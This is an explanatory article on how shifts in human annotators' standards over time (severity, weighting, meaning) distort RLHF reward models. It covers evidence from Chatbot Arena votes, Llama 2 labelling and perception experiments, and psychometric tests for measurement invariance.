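# Keeping reward models valid when human annotators change their standards

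## How human judgements train a reward model, and what can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. Annotators, often paid contractors, compare or rate the system's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to give any response a numerical score. Developers then train the system, called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

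The reward model's scores stand in for human verdicts on more responses than any team of annotators could judge. But annotators label the training data over weeks or months, and each label records only their verdict, not the rule they used to reach it. If their rule changes during that time, the early and late labels reflect different standards for a good response, and the reward model trains on both as if the standard had stayed the same.

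### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses from the company's models for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each comparison yields a preference label, which records that an annotator judged one of two responses to be better. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these labels. In the last step, the policy generated 256,000 responses, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher-scoring responses.

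The last two steps can repeat. Annotators compare responses from the improved policy, and the developer fits a new reward model and trains the policy again. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes this as the usual practice, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. One reason to repeat the steps is that labels seem to work best on responses from the current family of models. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert treats this as an important working assumption but concedes that the evidence for it is not well documented. He also describes vendors delivering labels in weekly batches, so the labels used to train a single reward model were collected on many different dates.

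### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is itself a language model with one part exchanged. Where the original has a final layer that produces probabilities for the next word, the reward model has a layer that produces a single number. To train that number on comparisons, developers need a rule connecting scores to choices, and the common one is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), presents it as the canonical basis for a reward model, and researchers still train on it, as in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models go wrong. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

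P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The formula implies a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each label it is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher. In the second case, training strongly raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The average loss over all the labels is lowest when the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

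The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the labels cannot determine the scores' overall level. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show more generally, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, even if the amount differs between prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

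The best policy here is the one that maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the size of the penalty set by a coefficient, β. Rafailov and colleagues show that this policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, small differences in score can have large effects on behaviour.

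The score in the formula depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who made the judgement or when, so the method assumes one fixed standard behind all the labels. It does allow for some inconsistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the Bradley-Terry model can be read as describing a noisy annotator, who has an underlying scale of value and sometimes answers against it. These errors average out as labels accumulate, but a systematic change in the standard does not. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard methods still treat such a change as noise and give outdated labels the same importance as fresh ones. It proposes a score that also depends on the time of the judgement.

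### Relative and absolute judgements

A preference label is a relative judgement of which response is better, even when the annotator can answer "much better" or "slightly better". An absolute judgement is about how good a single response is, or whether it is acceptable. Examples include star ratings and the thumbs-up button in a chat product. Lambert reports in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The InstructGPT contractors supplied both. Before ranking a set of responses, they gave each one an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice.

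A comparison records only that the annotator judged one response better than the other; both may have been wrong. A rating indicates how good a response is on its own, but it depends on where the annotator sets the standard for each score.

### What changes between rounds

Suppose average ratings fall between March and September. The responses may have become worse, the prompts may have become harder, the developer may have hired stricter annotators, or the same annotators may have become stricter. These causes have different consequences for a reward model, but we can't tell them apart from the average alone.

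New responses are the least troubling change in principle, because the response is an input to the reward model. The model may score unfamiliar responses inaccurately, but the old labels are still correct for the old responses. The annotator and the date are usually not inputs, so when a change in either would change the label, the reward model gets conflicting labels for the same input.

To measure how much a reward model depends on which annotators it learns from, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all the groups had passed the same screening and worked on the same project, so it is weak evidence of how a reward model would perform with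 a new vendor and new instructions.

The annotator standard is the rule, explicit or not, that an annotator uses to judge responses. It can change while the responses and the annotators stay the same. Some of the change at OpenAI was deliberate. During the InstructGPT project, the researchers revised their instructions to contractors as they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. They told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The comparisons used to train InstructGPT were therefore made under a different standard from those used to evaluate it.

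### Severity, weighting and meaning

Questionnaire researchers have studied this problem for longer. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues examined a programme intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had benefited them. Howard's explanation was that they had acquired a stricter idea of what counts as dogmatic.

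Health researchers now divide such shifts into three kinds, and Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, give the definitions. A patient's internal standards of measurement may change, or the importance of the different parts of the thing in question, or the patient's idea of what that thing is. Carried over to annotators, these become the components of a standard:

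- Severity is how good a response must be before an annotator accepts it or gives it a certain rating.
- Weighting is how much each quality, such as accuracy or warmth, counts in the judgement.
- Meaning is what annotators take a criterion such as "helpful" to refer to.

A shift in standards is a systematic change over time in any of the three. Without such a shift, ratings from two periods relate to the quality of the responses in the same way, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. Health researchers call a change in severity "recalibration", but engineers use that word for a repair in which they adjust old scores or the weight on old labels.

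Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies of patients and found that shifts were common but mostly modest. Of these studies, 130 detected at least one shift, but only 16% of the individual effects tested showed one. Median changes in severity were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and those in weighting or meaning were rarely above 0.15. These figures do not transfer to annotation, because patients judge their own changing health, while an annotator judges a text that a developer can save and show again. But they give some reason not to assume that only severity changes.

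Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. It substituted narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. A developer who combined the old and new answers as a single measure of harm would be mixing judgements based on two different criteria.

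### One pair of responses under several standards

For example, annotators might compare two responses to the same question. Response A is correct but curt, with an accuracy of 2 and a warmth of 0. Response B has an accuracy of 1 and a warmth of 2. Annotators at first give accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.25. A then scores 2 and B scores 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so annotators prefer A with probability sigmoid(2 − 1.5), or about 0.62.

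If the annotators become harsher and every response seems one point worse to them, the scores become 1 and 0.5. The difference is still 0.5, so the probability is still 0.62. This change would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons, because the ordering of responses stays the same.

If annotators then come to value warmth more, and its weight rises to 0.75, A still scores 2 but B scores 2.5. The probability that annotators prefer A falls to 0.38, although neither response has changed.

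Annotators can also make absolute judgements if they have an acceptance threshold and a "both are bad" button. This step follows *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which found that absolute verdicts on a public voting site drifted while relative ones held steady. In the paper's model, a voter rejects both responses when the better one falls short of the threshold. With the first set of weights, A scores 2, so the verdict is "A is better" at a threshold of 1.8. At a threshold of 2.2, the verdict becomes "both are bad", although A still ranks above B.

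| Standard | Score of A | Score of B | P(A preferred) | Threshold | Verdict, ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early standard | 2 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.8 | A is better |
| All scores one point lower | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.8 | Both are bad |
| Higher threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 2.2 | Both are bad |
| Warmth weighs 0.75 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.8 | B is better |
| "Accuracy" includes caveats | 1 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.8 | Both are bad |

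In the last row, the meaning of accuracy changes. Annotators begin to count a missing caveat as an inaccuracy, so A, which lacks a caveat, drops from 2 to 1 on accuracy. With the original weights, the probability is 0.38, the same as with the heavier weight on warmth. We therefore can't tell which change occurred from the share of votes for A on this one pair.

If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from before and after annotators changed how much weight they gave warmth, A wins half of them, and the loss is smallest when A and B have equal scores. The reward model ends up scoring the two responses equally, even though annotators tended to prefer one before the change and the other after it.

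Training the policy enlarges the effect. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and β is 0.25, the optimal policy produces A 88% of the time under the early scores and 12% of the time under the later ones. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. At that value, the optimal policy practically always produces A under the early scores and B under the later ones, though a real training run may not reach this optimum.

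### What a comparison cancels

Examination boards have long used comparisons to avoid the effects of differences in severity between judges. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) explains why this works by modelling the impression that script A makes on a judge as S_A − F + e_A, where S_A is the script's quality, F is the judge's severity and e_A is random error. The impression of script B is S_B − F + e_B. The judge picks the script that makes the better impression, so the outcome depends on the difference, S_A − S_B + e_A − e_B, in which F cancels. F can therefore differ between judges, or between two months of one judge's work, without affecting the outcome. The result of Rafailov and colleagues extends this to severity that differs from prompt to prompt, as when annotators become stricter about medical questions only.

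The cancellation requires F to be the same for both responses. Annotators who grow impatient with long answers have changed their weighting, even if they would describe the change differently. The task format can also reintroduce the effect of severity. Bramley notes that allowing ties would bring back differences in how broadly judges define "equal". A "both are bad" button removes pairs from the set of preference labels, and a higher threshold for acceptable responses removes more. If the removed pairs differ from the rest, the remaining labels shift too. Some developers build pairs from ratings, matching a highly rated response with a lower-rated one. When the two ratings date from different periods, the severities no longer cancel.

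Bramley says the whole method requires judges to share, to some extent, a conception of what makes one piece of work better than another. When judges meet this condition, comparisons can be very reliable. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays with a reliability of 0.97. Whitehouse and Pollitt add that the statistical model fails if judges disagree about what is good.

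A uniform change in severity cancels out in relative labels but not in ratings or acceptability labels. A change in weighting doesn't cancel out in any of them. In the example, the weight of warmth rises by 0.5, which raises B's score from 1.5 to 2.5. The difference between A and B changes by 0.5 times the difference in their warmth (0 − 2), so it goes from +0.5 to −0.5. If two responses were equally warm, the probability of preferring one to the other would stay the same whatever weight warmth had. A set of comparisons can therefore look stable merely because its pairs differ little in the quality whose weight has changed.

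## How annotators' standards have been seen to change

The most detailed evidence of a shift in standards comes from volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two AI models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Many of the models stayed the same for as long as the site offered them, so visitors judged the same pairs repeatedly. Chen and colleagues used these votes to test whether verdicts on unchanged models shifted over time.

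### Harsher verdicts on the same models

The site's public log holds about 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to mid-August 2024. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed versions, either dated snapshots that vendors publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or models with published weights. They excluded 23 model names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to a changing model.

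A simple average over these votes would mislead, because the mix of models changed as new ones arrived and old ones retired. The analysis therefore compares each pair with itself over time:

BothBad = α_p + β × Months + controls + error

BothBad is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. Each of the 2,231 model pairs has its own baseline, α_p (a fixed effect), which accounts for how good the two models are. β is therefore the average monthly change, within pairs, in the share of votes that reject both answers.

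The rejection rate rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and averaged 17.1%. By August 2024, the rate for a given pair was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023.

This estimate combines many short records. 92% of the votes were cast in 2024, and a typical pair was in use for only about two months. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month, so the long-run pace may be lower than the main figure. The direction is more certain, because rejections rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The average for these pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

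This change is barely visible in the site-wide figures because the models' answers improved as voters became harsher, and the two effects roughly offset each other. Voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024. The site's ratings imply a score of about 78% for an average August 2024 model against an average May 2023 one.

Voters' choices between models changed much less. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model 66.7% of the time, and the trend in this share during 2024 was 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The 95% interval allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over those seven months, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The share of ties also held steady, so the extra rejections replaced votes for a winner. Voters would produce this pattern if they became uniformly stricter.

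However, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its starting level in the first months of the data, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. From December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below the starting level. The share is also an average over many pairs, so it might not move if voters came to care more about warmth, because warm models would gain votes in some pairs as the stronger model and in others as the weaker one. The flat trend is good evidence that voters did not become careless, which would have pushed the share towards 50%, but weaker evidence that they kept giving qualities such as warmth the same weight.

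### Checking the prompts, the models and the site

The rise may reflect voters asking harder questions. The log contains no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language and length, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned to all the prompts by the same criteria. With controls for language, code, mathematics and difficulty, the rise was 1.63 points a month. On easy, single-turn English prompts, it was 1.30.

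Chen and colleagues also calculated how important the unrecorded features of prompts would have to be to explain the whole trend. If prompts could explain 2.6% of the variation in votes, a conventional assumption, these features would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones. If prompts could explain 10%, they would have to be only 2.7 times as important. Determining which assumption is closer would require the missing text. Frequently repeated prompts allow a more direct test, but the rise among them was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, which is inconclusive.

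A fixed model can also behave differently if the company running it changes a hidden instruction or a length limit. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues measured whether each model's answers had grown longer or shorter. Only eight of the 40 models counted as stable. Among the rest, llama-3-70b-instruct's answers grew by 5.9% a month. Rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month on pairs of stable models, and by 1.41 points a month on pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots.

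The site's programmers changed the code of the voting page 56 times. Giving each interval between changes its own baseline removes any jump that a change caused, and leaves a rise of 1.03 points a month. The rise appeared in all 28 versions of the analysis, with estimates ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month depending on the method.

### Which voters became stricter

A group of annotators can become harsher because its members do or because harsher people join, and both happened on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, giving each voter a separate baseline, and found a rise of 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, although only 11,642 votes allow that comparison. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in a household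 or office.

The analysis of newcomers used only each voter's first recorded vote. For each month later that a voter arrived, the probability of rejecting the same pair rose by 1.25 percentage points. If paid annotators behave like these voters, a developer will not keep the standard constant by retaining the same people or by replacing them.

One explanation is that people got used to better AI. Adaptation-level theory, an old idea in psychology, holds that people judge things against a reference formed by past experience. The data fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so any other influence that grew steadily would fit equally well. Seeing one strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, which suggests that if the reference is the cause, it moves slowly.

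The votes also can't show whether voters raised their threshold or looked more closely and noticed more flaws in the same answer. This matters for a reward model because closer scrutiny, unlike a higher threshold, can reverse the ranking of two answers. It lowers the rating of an answer with hidden errors more than the rating of one without them.

These voters chose to take part and had no written criteria, so paid annotators with detailed instructions may drift more slowly or differently. The log ends in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since then.

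### Removing the shared drift

If voters become stricter towards all models at once, the change on some pairs should predict the change on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 fixed models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how rejections changed from month to month using only the pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the verdicts on the pairs that did.

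Suppose rejections rise by 7 points on one model's pairs between March and June, and by 6 points on the other models' pairs. Subtracting the 6 points from the 7 leaves a change of 1 point specific to that model.

Before this adjustment, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in rejections, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that 17 unchanged models had become worse. After the adjustment, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

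The method doesn't require knowing why the verdicts changed, so its success doesn't prove that the voters were responsible. If prompts had become harder for every model alike, the subtraction would have removed that effect too. The method also wouldn't correct a change in weighting, which raises some models and lowers others. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models, because fixed models still receive new prompts.

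### Labels that change because the responses do

Meta's labels for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023, also changed over time, though perhaps not because of the annotators. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators chose the better of two responses and graded the strength of their preference on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Over time, strong preferences became rarer and weak ones more common. Meta attributes this to better responses. Each new version of the model supplied responses for later batches, and annotators found it harder to choose between two good ones.

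This is plausible, but the shares of each label can't confirm it. The same pattern would appear if annotators had become reluctant to call anything "significantly better", or if the prompts had changed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in the project that followed, Meta made prompts more complex after each round to target areas where the model lagged. The responses in Meta's batches also changed over time, whereas the models on Chatbot Arena stayed fixed across dates.

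The reward model's accuracy is equally ambiguous. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had graded "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those in the weakest category. If a test set went from an equal mix of the two to one "significantly better" pair in five, accuracy would fall from about 68% to 60% even if the annotators' standard stayed the same.

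A developer that mistakes a shift in annotators' standards for a change in the responses has little protection from outdated labels later. For Llama 3, Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data it had at the time, except pairs with similar responses. Under that policy, labels made under an outdated standard stay in the training data.

### When a category becomes rare

Improving a model's responses may also change annotators' standards. If safety training works, annotators see fewer harmful responses, and laboratory experiments suggest that they might then start to call milder ones harmful. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes seven experiments on this effect.

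In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For half the students, about half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, the share was the same for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. By the final 200 dots, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The students who saw a steady mix judged the same colours the same way at the start and the end.

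The effect still appeared when students knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was abrupt. In another experiment, Levari and colleagues told some students to judge each colour the same way throughout, and also gave some of them the chance to earn a $10 bonus for consistency. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect, but adding the bonus helped somewhat. The estimated effect was 22.0 with neither measure, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with both; these figures are regression coefficients, not percentage points. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

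The last experiment is closest to annotation. In it, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals that other people had already rated as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted earlier.

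A possible explanation is range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor describe in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025). According to the theory, people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have encountered. Once the clearest cases disappear, an ambiguous item ranks higher among those that remain. But Albrecht and Spektor also cite studies that found the effect in judgements of women's body size and not men's, so the effect may depend on what people already believe about a category.

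The direction of the effect depends on whether people get feedback. Airport baggage screeners and radiologists tend to make the opposite error, missing more targets when targets are rare. To reconcile the two findings, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 participants, who each did the task both with and without being told after every answer whether it was right. The share of dots from the blue end fell from 50% to 10%. As this happened, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the original study, and fewer with it. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that participants who had done the feedback version first did not show the original effect.

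Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Annotators who judge harmfulness often have no correct answer to learn from, so their situation resembles that of the people without feedback. Introducing test questions with known answers partway through a project might instead make its annotators more cautious.

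None of these experiments used AI responses, and each took place in a short session rather than over months. The closest work on labelling is *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment concerned with missed cases. It points out that annotators who see the same mix of cases can make the same errors. A majority vote then doesn't remove these errors, and a model trained on the labels can learn them. The same reasoning would apply if a whole team began to call mild responses harmful.

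### New instructions and growing experience

A developer can also change the standard deliberately, and then it changes for every annotator on the same day. OpenAI did this when it revised its instructions to contractors during the InstructGPT project.

Meta's work on Llama 2 gives a rough idea of how much annotators' instructions can matter. Its annotators compared some responses under guidelines for helpfulness and others under guidelines for safety. A detailed bomb-making guide might be the better response under the helpfulness guidelines and the worse one under the safety guidelines. Meta trained a separate reward model mainly on each kind of label. The safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of the safety comparisons but only 56.2% of the helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model did about equally well on both, at 62.8% for safety and 63.2% for helpfulness. These figures don't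 isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the prompts also differed between the two sets and each model's training data included some labels of the other kind. They do show that how much accuracy a reward model loses on the other kind of label can depend heavily on which kind it was mainly trained on.

Smaller edits can also make old and new labels hard to combine. The weakest of the four grades was "negligibly better / unsure" for Llama 2 and "marginally better" for Llama 3. Only the first scale had a suitable grade for an annotator who couldn't decide, so a developer who treats the two grades as equivalent is mixing uncertainty with slight preference.

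Annotators learn from the work even when their instructions stay the same. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examined how people's written answers changed as they gained experience recognising attempts at social influence. Their descriptions of the consequences became broader in 44% of cases. They also became more cautious, with 335 answers moving towards describing outcomes as possible and 74 towards describing them as definite. The paper concludes that annotators mostly refined their understanding, or changed its emphasis, rather than adopting a new concept.

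Annotators' standards can change between batches. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a small study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled items in two batches. One of them labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. This annotator labelled the batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each. The items were in random order, so a gradual change in the material can't explain the jump.

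The researchers had also hidden 80 repeated items to check each annotator's consistency. This annotator changed two of them to "annoying" and none from "annoying" to another label, which is too few changes to confirm or rule out a shift. When a label applies to 5% or 10% of items, 80 repeats contain only about four to eight relevant cases.

### Fatigue and distress

Annotators can also change within a single session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for this in CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat or truck. The dataset preserves the order of the answers, so they could compare each worker's first 100 answers with the second 100.

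Average accuracy was 94.9%, but the accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than 10 percentage points. If all the workers had kept to the average accuracy throughout, chance would have produced only one or two such falls. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. One of these nine dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch halfway through and then recovered. Another of the 18, who had failed the checks, was nearly perfect for 120 images before their accuracy fell sharply.

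These are failures of attention rather than shifts in standards, because the photographs have correct answers. They affected fewer than 1% of workers, but the task was short and easy, and longer and harder work may have larger effects. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A fall in specificity alone doesn't show that the radiologists were reading less well, because they may have become more cautious, which would be a change in severity.

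Distress could have a more directed effect than tiredness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators who work under sustained stress may come to reward different responses, particularly ones that offer early and strong emotional validation. They extend the Bradley-Terry model by letting the score depend on the annotator's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = sigmoid(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

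A reward model that isn't given the annotator's state learns from the average of these probabilities. In the example of the accurate but curt response A and the warmer response B, annotators preferred A with a probability of 0.62 under the original weights and 0.38 when warmth counted for more. If stress made warmth count for more in a quarter of the labels, the average would be 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38, or 0.56. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of 0.56 more precise but wouldn't bring it back to 0.62.

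Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that annotators who share working conditions may have correlated states, in which case a thousand of their labels carry less information than a thousand independent ones. High agreement between these annotators would not show that their standards had stayed the same, because they might all have shifted together.

This is still a hypothesis. The paper sets out five testable predictions and a plan for an audit and a pilot study, but it reports no measurements of annotators whose preferences changed under stress. By the paper's own account, most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who review harmful content, with less on people who compare responses. Strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs. Testing that would require records of what each annotator had seen and for how long, which public datasets usually lack.

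### Which part of the standard each cause changes

| Cause | Part of the standard most likely to change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Getting used to better AI | Severity | Harsher verdicts measured on Chatbot Arena; the cause is an inference |
| Harmful responses becoming rare | Severity, possibly meaning | Laboratory experiments with other materials |
| New instructions | Weighting or meaning, depending on the instruction | Developers' accounts of their own projects |
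| Experience with the task | Meaning, usually slightly | Changes in annotators' written answers |
| Fatigue | Often none; the labels become noisier | Accuracy measured in image labelling |
| Distress | Weighting | Hypothesis |
| Better responses or harder prompts | None | Meta's accounts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 |

Lyu and colleagues' measurements suggest that rarity changes people's severity, although Levari and colleagues describe its effect as an expanding concept, which sounds like a change in meaning. Lyu and colleagues' participants remained equally good at telling the colours apart, and only the point at which they answered "blue" moved. Comparisons of harmfulness would stay the same if annotators only lowered their threshold for harm, but some would reverse if annotators began to count something new as harm, such as a discouraging tone.

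Fatigue also affects comparisons, but in a more predictable way. If tired annotators choose at random in a fifth of cases, a preference of 0.62 becomes 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.60. The scores move closer together and keep their order. This would not hold if tired annotators used a shortcut, such as choosing the shorter response, because length would then influence their judgements more.

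## Testing whether ratings from two periods measure the same thing

A developer with ratings from March and September can test whether annotators applied the same standard in both months. Psychometricians devised the tests to check whether different groups, such as speakers of two languages, understand a questionnaire in the same way. The tests also work for ratings of AI responses if annotators scored each response on several criteria, but preference labels need different tests.

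### The definition and the model behind it

Measurement invariance has an exact definition, which the psychometrician Meredith published in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it for machine-learning readers. If x stands for the ratings, q for the true quality of a response and t for the period, ratings are invariant when

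F(x | q, t) = F(x | q)

for every level of quality and every period, where F is the distribution of the ratings. In other words, if we knew how good a response was, knowing when annotators rated it would not help us predict its ratings.

Nobody can observe q directly, so the tests rely on a model of how ratings depend on it. The usual one is the factor model:

x_i = intercept_i + loading_i × q + error_i

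Here x_i is the rating on criterion i, such as accuracy. The intercept is the average rating on that criterion for a response of quality zero, and analysts often set zero at the average quality in the first period. The loading is how many points the rating rises when quality rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the rating, including an annotator's inconsistency and any strength or weakness the response has on that criterion alone.

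In questionnaire terms, the responses are the objects measured, the criteria are the items and the periods are the groups. The model estimates quality from what the ratings on different criteria have in common. This method requires that responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others. If accuracy and warmth vary independently, the developer needs a model with two underlying qualities.

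### Four tests in sequence

Beribisky and Hancock (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models*. The analyst fits the model to both groups at once, then requires more of it to be equal between them at each step and checks whether the fit becomes clearly worse.

| Test | What must be equal in both periods | What failure suggests |
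|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which underlying quality | A change in meaning |
| Metric | The loadings as well | A change in weighting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | A change in severity on some criteria |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Noisier or more careful rating |

Suppose that in March, clarity ratings group with accuracy and completeness, while tone and tact form a second group. If clarity joins the second group by September, annotators may have started to read "clarity" as friendly wording. The configural test then fails, and the developer has no common scale on which to compare the two months. If the metric test fails, the same improvement in quality changes the rating on some criterion by a different amount in September than in March. If the scalar test fails, responses of the same quality receive different average ratings on some criterion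 in the two months, so a difference in averages no longer measures a difference in quality. Analysts often skip the strict test because a change in error variance doesn't affect the averages, but the test could still help detect tired annotators, whose ratings become less consistent.

Health researchers match the same parts of the model to the three kinds of response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) illustrates this with cancer patients who fill in a questionnaire before and after chemotherapy. If answers about relations at work begin to reflect physical health, the patients' concept of physical health has changed. If anxiety gains a larger loading on mental health, anxiety has become more important to them. If patients get used to nausea and report less of it at the same level of physical health, the intercept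 for nausea has fallen and their internal standard has changed.

For annotators, the match is less exact than the table suggests. A loading describes how closely ratings on one criterion follow general quality, which differs slightly from how much that criterion counts in an overall verdict. If annotators also gave an overall rating, the developer can test weighting more directly by predicting that rating from the criterion ratings and letting the coefficients differ between periods. Sawatzky and colleagues list such regressions among the methods for patients. A change in meaning can also look like a change in severity. If annotators begin to count a missing caveat as an inaccuracy, and most responses lack caveats, this will mainly lower the intercept for accuracy.

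### How much worse the fit may become

Each version of the model implies certain averages, variances and covariances for the ratings, and a chi-square statistic measures how far the data depart from them. Adding constraints never lowers the statistic. The chi-square difference test checks whether the rise is larger than expected by chance. With four criteria, one underlying quality and two periods, the metric test adds three constraints, and a rise of more than 7.8 is significant at the 5% level.

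Beribisky and Hancock describe two problems with this test. Analysts often take a non-significant result as evidence that the constraints hold, when it may only mean that the sample was small. And in a large sample, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. A developer with tens of thousands of ratings is more likely to face the second problem.

Analysts therefore also use indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the ratings are unrelated, and values near 1 indicate a good fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, the number of ways the data could contradict it. Verdam and colleagues report rules of thumb under which an RMSEA below 0.05 is a close fit and one below 0.08 is a reasonable fit. *Determinants of higher education teachers’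 intention to use technology-based exams* follows a common rule for invariance, which allows CFI to fall by at most 0.01 and RMSEA to rise by at most 0.015.

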